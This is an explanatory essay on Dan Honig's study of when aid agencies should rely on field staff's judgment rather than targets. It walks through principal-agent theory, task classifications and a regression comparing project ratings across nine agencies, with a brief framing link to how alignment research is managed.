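# Judgment and Measurement in the Management of Aid Agencies, and What the Evidence Implies for Alignment Research

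## Aid agencies and two ways of steering their work

Foreign aid agencies spend public money abroad on projects from paving roads to reforming courts. Some belong to a single government, as the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) did until their governments folded them into their foreign ministries. Others, such as the World Bank, answer to many governments. In both cases, the work happens far from the people who pay for it, and somebody has to decide what a project should do next when the original plan no longer suits the circumstances.

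Headquarters can keep that decision for itself, by setting targets beforehand and requiring reports against them, or leave it to staff on the spot. Dan Honig, a scholar of international development who had earlier worked for a small agricultural charity in East Timor, studied which choice produces better aid, and where. He published his findings in the book *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), written while he taught at Johns Hopkins University, and in a companion article, *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2018), which *International Organization* printed in 2019. In the article he also examined whether legislators who press an agency for measurable results harm the projects they want to improve.

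Alignment research aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, reliably do what they should. Like managers in aid agencies, its funders and laboratory managers delegate work to people who know more about it than they do, and must choose between steering by targets and trusting the researchers' judgment.

### From the legislature to the ministry

A project is a piece of work with a set place, start and end, and a plan that the agency approves in advance. In April 2017 the World Bank's board approved one project to improve education statistics in the Dominican Republic and another to raise farm productivity in Benin.

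The money for such projects comes from a legislature or, at a multilateral bank, from member governments that sit on an executive board. They decide how much the agency may spend and attach conditions. Headquarters turns the budget into programmes and writes the rules for spending it. A field office, usually in the recipient country's capital, works out the details with a ministry or a local government and supervises the work. The field office often hires a contractor, either a company or a non-profit, to give the training or oversee the building. The chain ends with the recipient government's own officials, and little will last without their cooperation. Some agencies work differently. World Bank money, for example, goes mostly to governments that carry out the projects themselves, with Bank staff supervising.

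Economists call a party that delegates work a principal and the party that does it an agent. Most parties in an aid agency's chain of delegation are both. Headquarters is the legislature's agent and the field office's principal, and the field office is its contractor's principal. The bodies at the top, which fund an agency and can punish it, make up its authorizing environment.

Autonomy, the room to act without permission from above, therefore exists at two levels. Agencies have varying degrees of autonomy from their authorizing environment, and field staff have varying degrees of autonomy from headquarters. In an early working paper, *Navigation by Judgment*, Honig (2014) expected the two to go together because constraints on autonomy "roll downhill". An agency that fears for its budget needs results to show, so its managers need field staff to produce them. Sometimes the legislature requires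 agencies by law to show results. In a policy brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Honig gave the example of the US Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which requires federal agencies to assess their performance in "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form".

Delegation is difficult because principals cannot see what their agents see, and no report can fully close that gap. Soft information is knowledge that only the person who gathered it can directly verify. The economist Jeremy Stein's example, which Honig borrowed, is a loan officer who has worked with the head of a small company and come to believe that this person is honest and hardworking. The officer may be right but has no document that would prove it to a superior. Aid workers have a good deal of similar knowledge, such as which officials in a ministry want a reform to succeed, or whether a project that looks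 healthy on paper is heading the wrong way.

### Indicators, targets and final ratings

An indicator is something staff track, such as the number of town employees who have attended a budgeting course. A target is the level an indicator should reach, usually by a set date. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that sets common standards for aid, uses "performance goal" for much the same thing. Its working definition (OECD, 2002) is a level of performance stated as a tangible, measurable objective, against which people can compare actual results. According to Honig, aid agencies control their agents mainly through targets and reports against them. Honig cited a 2016 OECD review that found USAID using about 200 standard indicators, down from 500, along with many custom ones.

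Targets can concern outputs or outcomes, and the difference matters a great deal. An output is what a project directly produces, such as people trained or clinics built. An outcome is the change those outputs are meant to cause, such as a town collecting its revenue and spending it sensibly. The distinction is one of degree. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome classification* describes a scheme in which World Bank evaluators sort results into four levels. In their transport example, preparing a transport plan is at the bottom and better household wellbeing is at the top. An agency may set targets at any level, but lower-level results come sooner and are easier to count. Honig's magazine article *The Power of Letting Go* (2019) cites a review of reporting by humanitarian charities in which 38 percent of indicators concerned outputs and only 3 percent concerned impact, the lasting difference to people's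 lives.

Unlike targets, which guide staff during a project, the final rating is the evaluators' assessment of the whole project after it has closed. Every World Bank project has a stated objective from the design stage. When the project ends, the Bank reviews its own work against that objective, and its evaluation office then checks the review, as the Independent Evaluation Group's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2020* (2020) explains. The outcome rating combines the relevance of the objectives, how far the project achieved them and how efficiently it did so. The 2023 edition of *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group* (2023) lists six grades, from highly satisfactory to highly unsatisfactory.

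Such a grade is a judgment of how well a project met its own aims, so a modest project that succeeds can outscore an ambitious one that falls short. Other agencies use different scales and evaluators, some on staff and some independent, so "satisfactory" may not mean the same thing at two agencies. Honig's statistical analysis uses ratings of this kind for more than 14,000 projects.

### Two ends of a scale

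Honig uses the term "navigation by judgment" for letting the judgment of field staff, rather than central control or preset targets, drive a project. *New perspective on aid delivery* (2018), an aid practitioner's review on the Devpolicy Blog, described it as the scope staff have to make their own decisions within the broad limits of a programme's design.

In the opposite approach, management by measurement, managers steer staff from above by setting measurable targets and requiring reports against them. Rules and approval procedures usually accompany the targets. Honig has also called this approach "navigation by measurement" and "navigation from the top".

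Honig noted that every aid agency uses some quantitative measurement and leaves its staff some discretion. Agencies therefore lie along a continuum, and their position depends on how far measurements determine what staff do. Ruth Levine, who directed a grant-making programme at the Hewlett Foundation, told Honig that she judges a new programme officer's grant proposal by how well the officer has thought through the risks and possibilities, not by whether she would have made the same choice. Levine also reads surveys in which grantees score the officers. This arrangement is still well towards the judgment end of the continuum, because the scores inform the assessment without settling it.

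The development economist Lant Pritchett, reviewing Honig's book, made a related distinction between two kinds of accountability. In "accounting-based" accountability, staff answer for their work with figures. In "account-based" accountability, they explain what they did and why, using figures where useful, to people able to judge whether the explanation is sound. On this view, a field officer who navigates by judgment is still accountable to others.

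*Actually Navigating by Judgment* (Honig, 2020) compares the benefits and costs of central control with those of relying on field staff's judgment. Central control gives managers oversight and gets different people in different places to do similar things. But it also makes a project slower to adapt, and staff may keep pursuing a target after it stops making sense. Relying on judgment encourages initiative and makes use of soft information, and it may attract people who like having some say in their work. But field staff make mistakes, and a few will use their freedom for private ends or become too close to the officials they deal with.

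### A road in Turkey, a justice system in Sudan

To show why no single method of accountability suits all aid work, Honig imagined asking strangers how they would hold staff accountable for helping to build a road network in Turkey, and for helping to build a justice system in Sudan. Honig suspected that the strangers would give different answers, even though they might know little about either job.

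One difference between the jobs is verifiability, which is how far an outsider can check, in time to act on it, whether the work is achieving its purpose. An inspector can drive the road, measure its length and test its surface, and a road that passes is most of what the agency was paying for. A justice system also offers plenty to count, such as judges trained, courtrooms opened and cases closed, but these counts are much weaker evidence that it is achieving its purpose. Courts can close more cases because they have become fairer and quicker, or because judges have stopped listening. Honig includes good schooling among the things that are hard to count "quickly and accurately", and a measure that arrives years after the last lesson is little help in steering the project that funded the lessons.

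How easily aid work can be verified depends on the task rather than the sector. Delivering vaccines and strengthening a national health system are both health work, but Honig would give the teams doing them quite different reporting arrangements.

The jobs also differ in predictability, meaning how well a plan made at the start will fit later conditions. The engineers' schedule for a road may hold until the road is finished in a settled country, but in a fragile one the ministry that signed the agreement may have a new head, or no budget, by the second year. Honig describes a hypothetical agency that plans to teach young people a trade in partnership with a country's Ministry of Youth and Sports. A year in, the minister falls out of favour with the prime minister, and the next minister is likely to sideline anything closely tied to the last one. A well-informed field officer sees this coming,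 brings more career civil servants onto the project's steering committee and consults the minister less. Planners could not have written that step into the original design, and the officer could not have proved to headquarters that it was needed, so it happens only if the officer is free to act on a hunch.

The Turkish road and the Sudanese courts differ in both verifiability and predictability, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. Mixed cases separate the two. An inspector could still check each stretch of a road in Sudan, though fighting or a change of government might force a new route. In a very stable country, a plan for court reform might hold for years while nobody outside could say whether justice had improved. Duncan Green (2018), in *Book Review*, described Honig's scheme as a two-by-two grid with verifiability along one side and predictability along the other,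 and the mixed cases fill its two remaining corners.

The dimensions are somewhat related, though. Honig argued that unpredictable places also tend to be harder to understand from a distance, because the official hierarchy is a poor guide to whose approval matters. An agency that moves a project from a stable country to a fragile one may therefore find the work harder to check as well as harder to plan.

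### What Honig claims

Honig argues that agencies gain more from letting field staff steer, rather than controlling them tightly, when the setting is less predictable and the task is harder to verify. This is because targets lead staff to neglect other parts of their work, and tight controls stop them from learning or doing things that would help.

Measurement therefore suits some tasks. For a road or a dam, Honig wrote, navigation by judgment is "unnecessary, and maybe even costly". In *The Power of Letting Go* he went further and said he strongly supports paying for performance where a task is relatively verifiable. When an agency can measure the result it wants, it should do so and push staff towards that result. Honig objects to using the same method where the available number is a poor stand-in for the goal.

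In the article, Honig expected every agency to do worse as conditions become less predictable, and predicted only that performance would fall less at agencies with more autonomy. Because the prediction is about the size of the decline, an autonomous agency could still do worse than a tightly controlled one in a predictable country.

Honig calls relying on human judgment a second-best strategy, to be used where its errors do less damage than the distortions caused by control. He thinks it would be better to specify the desired result, observe it accurately and reward people for achieving it, but that this is out of reach for many aid tasks, perhaps the vast majority.

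If the right amount of control depends on the task and the place, a sensible agency would loosen control in Sudan and tighten it in Turkey. Honig argued that agencies with nervous or hostile political overseers are less able to do so. They need numbers to defend their budgets, so they keep setting targets even where their own managers doubt that the targets help.

Honig's account could be wrong, and he described what evidence would show that. If autonomy mainly gives staff room to drift, misjudge or serve themselves, it should do the most damage where headquarters finds the damage hardest to notice, in unpredictable countries and on tasks that are hard to check. Honig expected judgment to be worth most in those same conditions, so the two accounts lead to opposite predictions about the same projects.

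## The theory of why targets help some tasks and harm others

Honig's case against targets for hard-to-check work draws on theories that economists developed in the 1990s, mostly about private firms. The economists wanted to explain why so many employers pay a flat salary when they could measure output and offer a bonus, and why bosses so often leave decisions to their subordinates. They found that control has several drawbacks. These depend on different features of the work, so an agency can suffer from one without suffering from the others.

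### Effort moves to whatever managers count

In the simplest economic account of delegation, an agent has one task, and a reward for doing it well makes the agent try harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered agents with several tasks, or one task with several aspects. Rewarding one task or aspect also draws attention away from the others. Their leading example was an American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

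Rewarding only the part of a job that can be counted can greatly reduce the value of the whole. Suppose a field officer has ten hours to divide between work that headquarters counts, such as running courses for town officials, and work that it can't count, such as helping those officials use what they learned. Suppose also that the value of the work is the square root of the product of the counted and uncounted hours, so courses without follow-up are worth nothing. An officer who spends five hours on each produces a value of 5. If headquarters offers a bonus for each course and the officer moves to nine hours of courses and one of follow-up, the value falls to 3, while the number headquarters sees rises by 80 percent. The bonus might also persuade the officer to work longer, but at the new split it would take almost 17 hours to produce the original value.

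In Holmstrom and Milgrom's basic model the shift is more extreme, because the agent finds an hour on one task exactly as burdensome as an hour on another. Even a small bonus then leads the agent to put all their effort into the counted task. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the work is worthless without the uncounted task, the best contract of the kind they studied is a fixed wage with no bonus. The proof assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that on a fixed wage they are willing to divide their time as the employer asks. The case for trusting aid workers needs a similar assumption, because a fixed wage and discretion would poorly suit an officer who does nothing without a bonus.

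Targets may harm an agency's work even when the indicators are accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom pointed out that contracts for commercial buildings often reward finishing on time, while contracts for remodelling a house seldom do, even though delays can make a homeowner's life miserable. Homeowners can measure delays as easily as companies can. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that the contracts differ because commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check its quality, and a builder in a hurry can't easily skimp. Whether to reward speed therefore depends on how well the buyer can measure everything else. By the same reasoning, a target for the number of trainees can harm a training project if nobody can check the rest of the work, even if the count is perfectly accurate.

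The harm isn't inevitable. If doing the counted task makes the uncounted one easier, rewarding the first can help both. An officer who runs more courses might get to know more officials and find follow-up easier. Managers can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest, and use stronger rewards for the first. An aid agency could set strict targets for the builder of a new courthouse and none for the advisers who work with its judges. This remedy fails when one person has to do both kinds of work, as a good trainer often must.

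### Staff who expect to be overruled stop finding things out

Close supervision can do harm even with no bonus or target attached. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A minister who signs whatever the civil servants put forward has formal authority but little real authority.

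In their model, applied to an aid agency, headquarters and a field officer must choose among projects that look alike at first. At least one is so bad that neither would pick blindly. Each can put effort into finding out which project is which. If headquarters finds out, it picks the project it likes best. If only the officer finds out, headquarters accepts the officer's proposal because it has no better information. The officer's effort is therefore useful only when headquarters hasn't found out for itself.

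Let *E* be the chance that headquarters learns enough to decide for itself, and *e* the chance that the officer learns the answer. The officer gains a benefit *b* from getting a favourite project through, so raising *e* brings an expected gain at the rate (1 − *E*) × *b*. Suppose the total effort of looking, measured in the same units as *b*, is *ce*²/2, where a higher *c* means that looking is harder. Raising *e* then takes extra effort at the rate *ce*, and the officer stops looking when this equals the expected gain, at *e* = (1 − *E*) × *b*/*c*. If *b* equals *c*, then *e* = 1 − *E*, so raising the chance that headquarters will take over the decision from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the officer's chance of learning the answer from 0.8 to 0.2.

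This shows a drawback of control, but it does not show that delegation is better. Suppose headquarters' favourite project is worth 1 to headquarters, and the officer's favourite is worth half as much to it on average. Under light oversight, headquarters can expect 0.2 from its own choices and 0.32 from the officer's proposals (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.52 in all. Under heavy oversight, it can expect 0.8 from its own choices and 0.02 from the officer's proposals, or 0.82 in all, even though the officer has nearly stopped looking. Even if the two always wanted the same project, light oversight would only match heavy oversight, at 0.84.

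The effort headquarters must put into its own learning can change the result, but those calculations leave it out. An engineer in Washington can learn most of what matters about a Turkish road from drawings and test results. Learning which faction in a Sudanese ministry will block a reform could take years and perhaps require moving to Khartoum. Aghion and Tirole similarly concluded that the principal should keep decisions about which she is already very well informed.

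In the model, headquarters overrules the officer only when it knows better. Real aid agencies also bind their staff with plans and targets set in advance, which apply whether or not headquarters has learned anything since. A road plan may contain a lot of useful knowledge, but a two-year-old plan for working with a ministry whose leadership has changed twice contains much less. Staff who have to follow it lose their initiative, and headquarters gains little in exchange.

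A promise from managers to stop interfering is not enough either, because a boss who happens to learn the facts will be tempted to step in, and staff know it. Aghion and Tirole suggested that a manager with too many subordinates can make a more believable promise to leave them alone, because the manager has no time to do otherwise. A manager can also build a reputation for overruling staff only on important matters. Honig concluded from their work that field staff need real authority and incentives to use their judgment, not just formal permission.

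### Knowledge that can't travel and approvals that take time

A field officer may find out what matters and want to report it, but have no way of convincing anyone. In *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002), Stein worked out how this affects an organisation. He wanted to explain why big banks that buy small ones often cut back on lending to small businesses, including loans that appear to have been profitable.

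A loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, might spend months getting to know local firms. An officer who runs an independent bank can use that research to decide how to lend the bank's money. If the officer works for a large bank, somebody higher up may decide that prospects look better in Tulsa and move the money there. The officer can't prove that the Little Rock borrowers are honest and hardworking, so the research is wasted. Expecting this, the officer does less research.

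The large bank has an advantage too, since it can shift money from a place with poor prospects to one with good ones, and independent banks can't. In Stein's model, the balance between the two effects depends on the kind of information the bank uses. For a home mortgage, the bank can learn much of what it needs to know from the income on an applicant's tax returns, which anyone in the hierarchy can check. With such evidence, a hierarchy can make local managers do more research, because good evidence gets them a larger budget. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, the boss's authority discourages staff more generally.

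So the staff of a hierarchy such as an aid agency can look very busy while neglecting to find out things that won't fit in a report. Stein expected this to happen when staff can, with enough effort, turn some of what they know into documents, because they then put too much effort into writing reports.

Banking offers some evidence for the mechanism. *Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Small Firms* (Stein 2015) cites a 2009 study by Jose Liberti and Atif Mian, which found that when loan applications went further up a bank's hierarchy, decisions relied less on credit officers' personal assessments and more on hard data. Since all the applications were within one bank, differences between banks can't explain the pattern. But a bank has a safeguard that many aid agencies lack, because it eventually learns which borrowers repaid, and so which officers are good judges of character. An agency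 that trusts an adviser's reading of a justice ministry may never find out so clearly whether the adviser was right.

Control also slows decisions, which Honig treated as a separate problem from lost information. Speed matters when conditions change, even if headquarters would readily believe the field officer, whereas soft information can be valuable even in a country where little changes. Suppose approval for a change of plan takes three months. If conditions shift every two years, the project spends an eighth of its time on an outdated plan. If they shift every six months, it spends half its time that way. Aghion and Tirole reached a related result for firms, that a boss is more likely to approve a subordinate's proposal after only a quick look when the decision is more urgent.

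### What control protects against

Tight control makes it harder for staff to take bribes, pursue pet projects, or defend a ministry that the agency ought to be pressing.

Checking need not stifle initiative when everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrasted their model with models of embezzlement and tax evasion, in which more checking simply makes people behave better. Checking reduces initiative when staff have to discover what the right action is. An agency can therefore audit every expense claim and still let the officer who filed it decide whom to invite onto a steering committee. Many arguments about red tape in aid would be easier to follow if people said whether they meant checks for wrongdoing or control over staff decisions.

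Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. Honig gave the example of policing, where relying on officers' judgment can lead to different treatment by race, though he added that it is unclear whether tight control of officers does better. In aid, an officer who chooses which villages get a clinic could favour relatives. A published formula based on population and distance prevents that and lets villages that lose out check the calculation, though it will also produce some poor choices.

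Some work mainly requires consistency. Honig compared it to baking a cake, where following the recipe exactly gives the best result. A nurse who varies a vaccine dose on a hunch is making a mistake, however well she knows the child. Honest, capable people also misjudge things. A field officer new to a country may take a charming minister at his word and be irritated by a rule that exists because several earlier ministers misled officers in the same way.

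Targets have the same benefits in fragile countries and on tasks that are hard to check, where fraud and favouritism may be easier. Honig's argument is about whether the harm from targets grows faster in these settings than the harm from going without them, and the theory so far does not settle that.

### Sorting tasks by what managers can see

Political scientists and development scholars have classified public work in ways that help to show which tasks targets harm. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, asked in *Bureaucracy* (1989) whether an agency's managers can observe their staff's daily work and whether they can observe its results. Wilson called the daily work "outputs", a word aid agencies use differently.

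Wilson called an agency a production agency if its managers can see both the work and its results, as in much of tax collection. An army in peacetime is a procedural agency. Officers can watch soldiers drill but can't tell whether the drill would win a war, so they insist on correct procedure. In wartime it becomes a craft agency, because commanders often can't see what a unit is doing but soon find out whether it took the hill. Wilson's examples of coping agencies, where managers can see neither the work nor its results, included schools and police patrols. Managers there tend to fall back on whatever they can see, such as paperwork or complaints.

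The Turkish road is close to production work, and the Sudanese courts are close to coping work. Craft work fits poorly on a single scale from measurement to judgment, because it can combine strict targets with wide freedom of method. If an agency can check the result, it can set a firm target for that result and let staff choose how to reach it. In cash-on-delivery aid, which is based on this idea, a donor pays a government for verified results and lets the government choose the method.

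*Solutions When the Solution is the Problem* (Pritchett and Woolcock, 2004) classifies services by how much discretion and how many transactions they require. A service is discretionary if providers have to act on important but incomplete information, so that nobody can reduce the decision to a procedure. Whether they chose correctly depends on circumstances that are hard to assess before or afterwards. A service is transaction-intensive if it requires many separate dealings, usually face to face. The paper calls work that needs discretion but few transactions "policies", work that needs many transactions but little discretion "programmes", and work that needs a lot of both "practices". Most sectors contain all three, as some of the paper's examples show.

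| Sector | Policy | Programme | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Designing the curriculum | Providing school lunches | Teaching a class |
| Health | Running public information campaigns | Vaccinating children | Treating the sick |
| Law enforcement | Defining crimes in law | Directing traffic | Handling individual conflicts |
| Irrigation | Siting the main canals | Providing standpipes in every village | Sharing out the water |

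Large organisations can manage policies with a few experts and programmes with thousands of staff who follow a script, but they struggle with practices. A teacher, for example, makes many small decisions in a day, and the right ones depend on the class, the school and the teacher's own personality. Pritchett and Woolcock thought that big bureaucracies deal badly with such work because they keep trying to turn it into a policy or a programme. When a practice succeeds somewhere, experts look for its policy implications and staff write it up as a best-practice manual for others to copy.

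The column of policies also shows that a decision can require judgment without requiring the judgment of field staff, which is easy to overlook when applying Honig's argument. A central bank can't set interest rates by formula, and Pritchett and Woolcock called Alan Greenspan, then head of America's central bank, "a maestro, not a machine". But a few people at the centre make that judgment. Difficulty in checking a decision is a reason to rely on somebody's judgment, but it is a reason to rely on field staff's judgment only when they know things that the centre doesn't, as they usually do when the work consists of thousands of local dealings.

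### Measuring to learn and measuring to control

In most of these theories, measurement causes harm when somebody uses it to reward, punish or overrule people. But people also measure things to learn what is happening. Honig's contrast between judgment and measurement tends to merge these two uses, although a field officer who relies on judgment may want more data than one who works to targets. A quick survey might show the officer that half of a town's new taps have run dry, and that a trusted local official has been hiding it.

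In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the distortion comes from tying pay to the measure. If the employer collects exactly the same figures but pays a flat wage, the agent has no reason to move effort from one task to the other. In an aid agency, staff will treat a number as a target if a low result means that the project loses money or the officer loses a promotion, whatever the agency calls it. If a manager responds to a low result by calling to ask why, the agency may be learning from it.

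Keeping the uses apart is difficult, though. Honig observed that USAID's indicators influence what staff do even if nobody intended them to centralise control. An officer who knows that headquarters will see the number of courses has some reason to keep that number high, even if no bonus depends on it.

Aghion and Tirole modeled a further obstacle: a subordinate whose wishes differ enough from the boss's will hold back information that would help the boss investigate, because a well-informed boss may overrule the subordinate. A subordinate whom the boss can't overrule can share it without that risk. Aghion and Tirole doubted that this last result would hold in every richer version of the model, and they found that a subordinate whose interests are close to the boss's may share more. Still, the model suggests that an agency that wants frank reports about failing projects may have to give up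 some of its power to act on them.

### Why agencies control more than the work requires

Honig's explanation for excessive control starts with insecure agencies, which need numbers to defend their budgets. Measurement also makes these agencies look well run. When looking successful conflicts with being successful, Honig expected an insecure agency to favour looking successful.

Such an agency has other reasons to keep tight control. Standard rules produce data that are easier to add up and present, and they reduce the chance that one field officer will cause a scandal. Fear also makes agencies reject worthwhile risks. A project with a one-in-three chance of transforming a ministry might be worth far more on average than a safe series of workshops, but an agency that expects punishment for failure will choose the workshops.

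Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID whom Honig quoted, called the result "Obsessive Measurement Disorder". He complained that congressional oversight committees wanted ever more information, controls and reports, and that professional staff spent their time on these instead of aid programmes. His job had put him in a good position to know this, but he was not a neutral judge of Congress. The legislators were answering to taxpayers who never see the projects and have few ways other than such reports to find out whether the money did any good.

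Even an agency with friendly funders may drift towards too much control, for a reason Honig gave in a recorded talk about his book. Other people can see the mistakes staff make when they have too little supervision, but usually can't see what staff fail to do when they have too much. For example, auditors will find out if a field officer gives a grant to a crook. But if the officer notices that a minister is about to lose office, and does nothing because the approved plan is to work with that minister, the project fades after the reshuffle and the agency will probably attribute this to politics in its final report.

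A manager who learns only from visible mistakes will add a rule after each one and seldom see a reason to remove any. This explains why control tends to increase, but not whether a particular agency has too much of it, or by how much, because some agencies may have started with far too little.

### What the theories predict

The harms of control should appear under different conditions. Distorted effort depends mainly on how easily the work can be verified, because it arises when some of the work isn't measured. Slow response depends on how predictable the setting is. Soft information should matter most when a task is hard to check and the setting is hard to understand from a distance, but it keeps some of its value in calm countries. Lost initiative depends on how much headquarters could have learned by itself. If autonomous agencies turn out to cope better in fragile countries, several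 of these mechanisms could be responsible, and we won't be able to tell which from that finding.

Honig theorized that the benefits of autonomy would rise to a peak and then fall, as staff with too much freedom began to take projects in the wrong direction. On the rival view, the main effect of autonomy is that staff misuse it in this way, and the misuse does the most harm where monitoring is hardest.

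This rival has better theoretical support than one might expect, some of it from the economists on whom Honig relied. Holmstrom and Milgrom compared a salesperson on commission with a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. The commission draws the salesperson towards the firm's work, so the firm can tolerate some private business in office hours. The bureaucrat has no such incentive, so the employer has to forbid it. They concluded that employers should restrict staff *more* when performance is hard to measure, and described the rigid rules of bureaucracy as an optimal response to that difficulty.

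Holmstrom and Milgrom had some evidence from Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, who had studied how firms in the electronic components industry sold their goods. The best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales staff rather than independent representatives was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. One explanation Holmstrom and Milgrom offered was that a firm can more easily stop its own employees from selling other companies' products.

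Aghion and Tirole described a similar pattern at General Electric in the 1980s, where managers had more freedom in businesses with good performance measures. Head office set strict budgets and bonuses for the company's long-established businesses and otherwise paid them little attention. It involved itself closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where bonuses were harder to design.

These economists agree with Honig that strong rewards are a bad idea when the available measure captures only part of the job. But in the economists' examples, the employer uses rules or closer supervision instead, while Honig would have the agency rely on the judgment of its field staff.

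Neither example transfers neatly to aid. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplified model, the activities the employer forbids benefit only the agent. Their result supports a ban on field officers running side businesses, but it offers little guidance on whether an officer should be free to redesign a training course. General Electric's head office could presumably learn a lot about aircraft engines by taking an interest. An aid agency's headquarters may take just as much interest in a Sudanese ministry and still know little about what is happening there.

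Whether local discretion does more good than harm therefore depends on how often field staff use their freedom for the project rather than for themselves, and on how much headquarters can really learn. The models take both as given. The value of local judgment and the opportunity to abuse it should both grow as a setting becomes harder to understand from outside, and Honig's comparison of nine agencies can reveal only the net effect. If autonomous agencies' ratings fall less steeply than others' as countries become more fragile, the benefits of judgment probably outweigh the harm from abuse there. A steeper fall would suggest the opposite. If the two declines are equally steep, the effects may be cancelling out, so this would not show that control does no harm.

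## The statistical comparison of nine agencies

Honig needed ratings from many agencies to find out whose projects hold up best in fragile countries, but nobody had collected these ratings in one place. He approached the ten national donors that delivered the most aid directly in 2010, the largest multilateral agencies and a few others where he had contacts. Some, including the American, Canadian and Swedish agencies, didn't give their projects overall ratings. The African Development Bank did, but Honig couldn't get them. He ended up with ratings from nine agencies.

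Only the World Bank published its ratings in a usable form. The Asian Development Bank and DFID released theirs after formal information requests. The European Commission and KfW, Germany's development bank, did so under confidentiality agreements, and the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, also supplied data. Honig hired freelancers to extract ratings from individual evaluation reports for the remaining three: Germany's technical assistance agency (GIZ), the Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA) and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD).

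Honig called the result the Project Performance Database. It holds more than 14,000 projects, some of them 50 years old. His main analysis uses 9,312 of them, in 140 countries, because the index he used to represent predictability starts in 1994. Most agencies rated projects from 1 to 6, and he rescaled the others' ratings to match. The average rating was 4.3, which Honig thought highly likely to overstate the agencies' performance.

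### Scoring countries and agencies

The State Fragility Index, from the Center for Systemic Peace, gives each country a yearly score from 0 (stable) to 25 (fragile), covering security, politics, the economy and social conditions. In 2014 Armenia scored 7 and Nigeria 17, about one standard deviation below and above the average in Honig's data, which makes them convenient to compare.

Autonomy was harder to score because no survey measured how much freedom each agency gave its own staff. Honig built a scale from five indicators in the surveys that monitored the Paris Declaration, a 2005 agreement in which donors and recipient governments promised to make aid more effective.

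Two of the five indicators concern an agency's political security. One is how much of its aid comes without a requirement to buy from the donor's own country, since an agency that needs domestic political support may have to buy domestic goods. The other is how closely its payments match its forecasts, since nervous or interfering legislators can disrupt a budget. The other three indicators concern the agency's willingness to give up control: whether it uses the recipient government's financial systems, whether it uses that government's purchasing systems, and whether it avoids setting up separate project offices that follow the donor's rules. Honig averaged the indicators over the three survey rounds, from 2005 to 2010, to give each agency a single score between 0 and 1. The nine agencies' scores range from 0.56 for the European Commission to 0.80 for DFID.

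As a check, he asked aid experts to rate, from 1 to 7, how far each agency's field offices could make decisions that significantly affected projects. A typical respondent was a senior official in the aid-management unit of a recipient country's finance ministry. Honig discarded answers that made no sense, such as ratings of the Asian Development Bank from people who had worked only in Africa, which left 28 respondents. Their ratings correlated at 0.73 with his scale, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is good support for a scale built from such indirect measures, although the panel was small and not everyone rated every agency.

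### Comparing each agency with itself

A project rated 4 by one agency may not be more successful than a project rated 3 by another. Honig therefore used agency fixed effects, which in practice compare each project with its own agency's average. DFID's projects averaged 4.6 and the World Bank's 4.1, so a project rated 4 was below average at DFID and about average at the Bank. If an agency overrates all its projects by the same amount, its average rises by that amount too, and the comparison doesn't change.

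For project *i*, in country *j*, run by agency *k*, the equation is:

*Rating*ᵢⱼₖ = β₁*F*ⱼ + β₂(*F*ⱼ × *A*ₖ) + β₃*X*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ + *a*ₖ + εᵢ

*F* is the country's fragility and *A* is the agency's autonomy. *X* stands for other features of the project, such as its size. The agency effect is *a*, and *c* is a similar effect for each country, which Honig included in some versions of the equation. Everything else that affects the rating goes into ε. Each extra point of fragility changes a project's expected rating by β₁ + β₂*A*, so the effect of fragility depends on the agency's autonomy. β₂ should be positive if Honig is right and negative if staff mainly misuse their freedom.

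The equation has no separate term for autonomy. Each agency has a single autonomy score for the whole period, so the agency effect absorbs any constant advantage or disadvantage that comes with autonomy, along with everything else about the agency that stays the same.

### The main result

Honig estimated β₁ at −0.170 and β₂ at 0.205. For an agency with an autonomy score of 0.56, each additional point of fragility therefore changes the expected rating by −0.170 + (0.205 × 0.56), or about −0.055. Moving from a country like Armenia to one like Nigeria, which is ten points higher on the index, lowers that agency's expected rating by about 0.55 points. For an agency with an autonomy score of 0.80, the same move lowers the expected rating by only about 0.06 points.

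Those two agencies are the extremes. More than two-thirds of the projects belong to agencies with scores from 0.61 (the World Bank) to 0.67 (the Asian Development Bank), for which the formula gives falls of 0.45 and 0.33 respectively. A difference of 0.12 on a six-point scale would be hard to notice in any one project. Fragility and autonomy also explain little about why a particular project succeeds. When Honig rescaled the ratings to make the agencies comparable and left out agency, country and sector effects, fragility, autonomy and their combination accounted for 2.5 percent of the variation.

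A cruder comparison gives a similar result. Honig split the agencies at the average autonomy score and the countries at the average fragility score. At the less autonomous agencies, ratings were 0.39 standard deviations lower in the more fragile countries than in the less fragile ones. At the more autonomous agencies, the difference was 0.17 standard deviations.

The size of the result depends on what else the equation controls for. Honig added country effects, which compare projects with others in the same country, and effects for 222 detailed sectors, which compare projects with others of the same type. The standard error in the last column measures uncertainty. If the true value were zero, an estimate more than about twice its standard error would seldom arise by chance.

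| Effects included | Projects | Fragility (β₁) | Fragility × autonomy (β₂) | Standard error of β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 9,312 | −0.170 | 0.205 | 0.046 |
| Agency and country | 9,312 | −0.149 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Agency and sector | 7,370 | −0.112 | 0.113 | 0.055 |
| Agency, country and sector | 7,370 | −0.087 | 0.107 | 0.059 |

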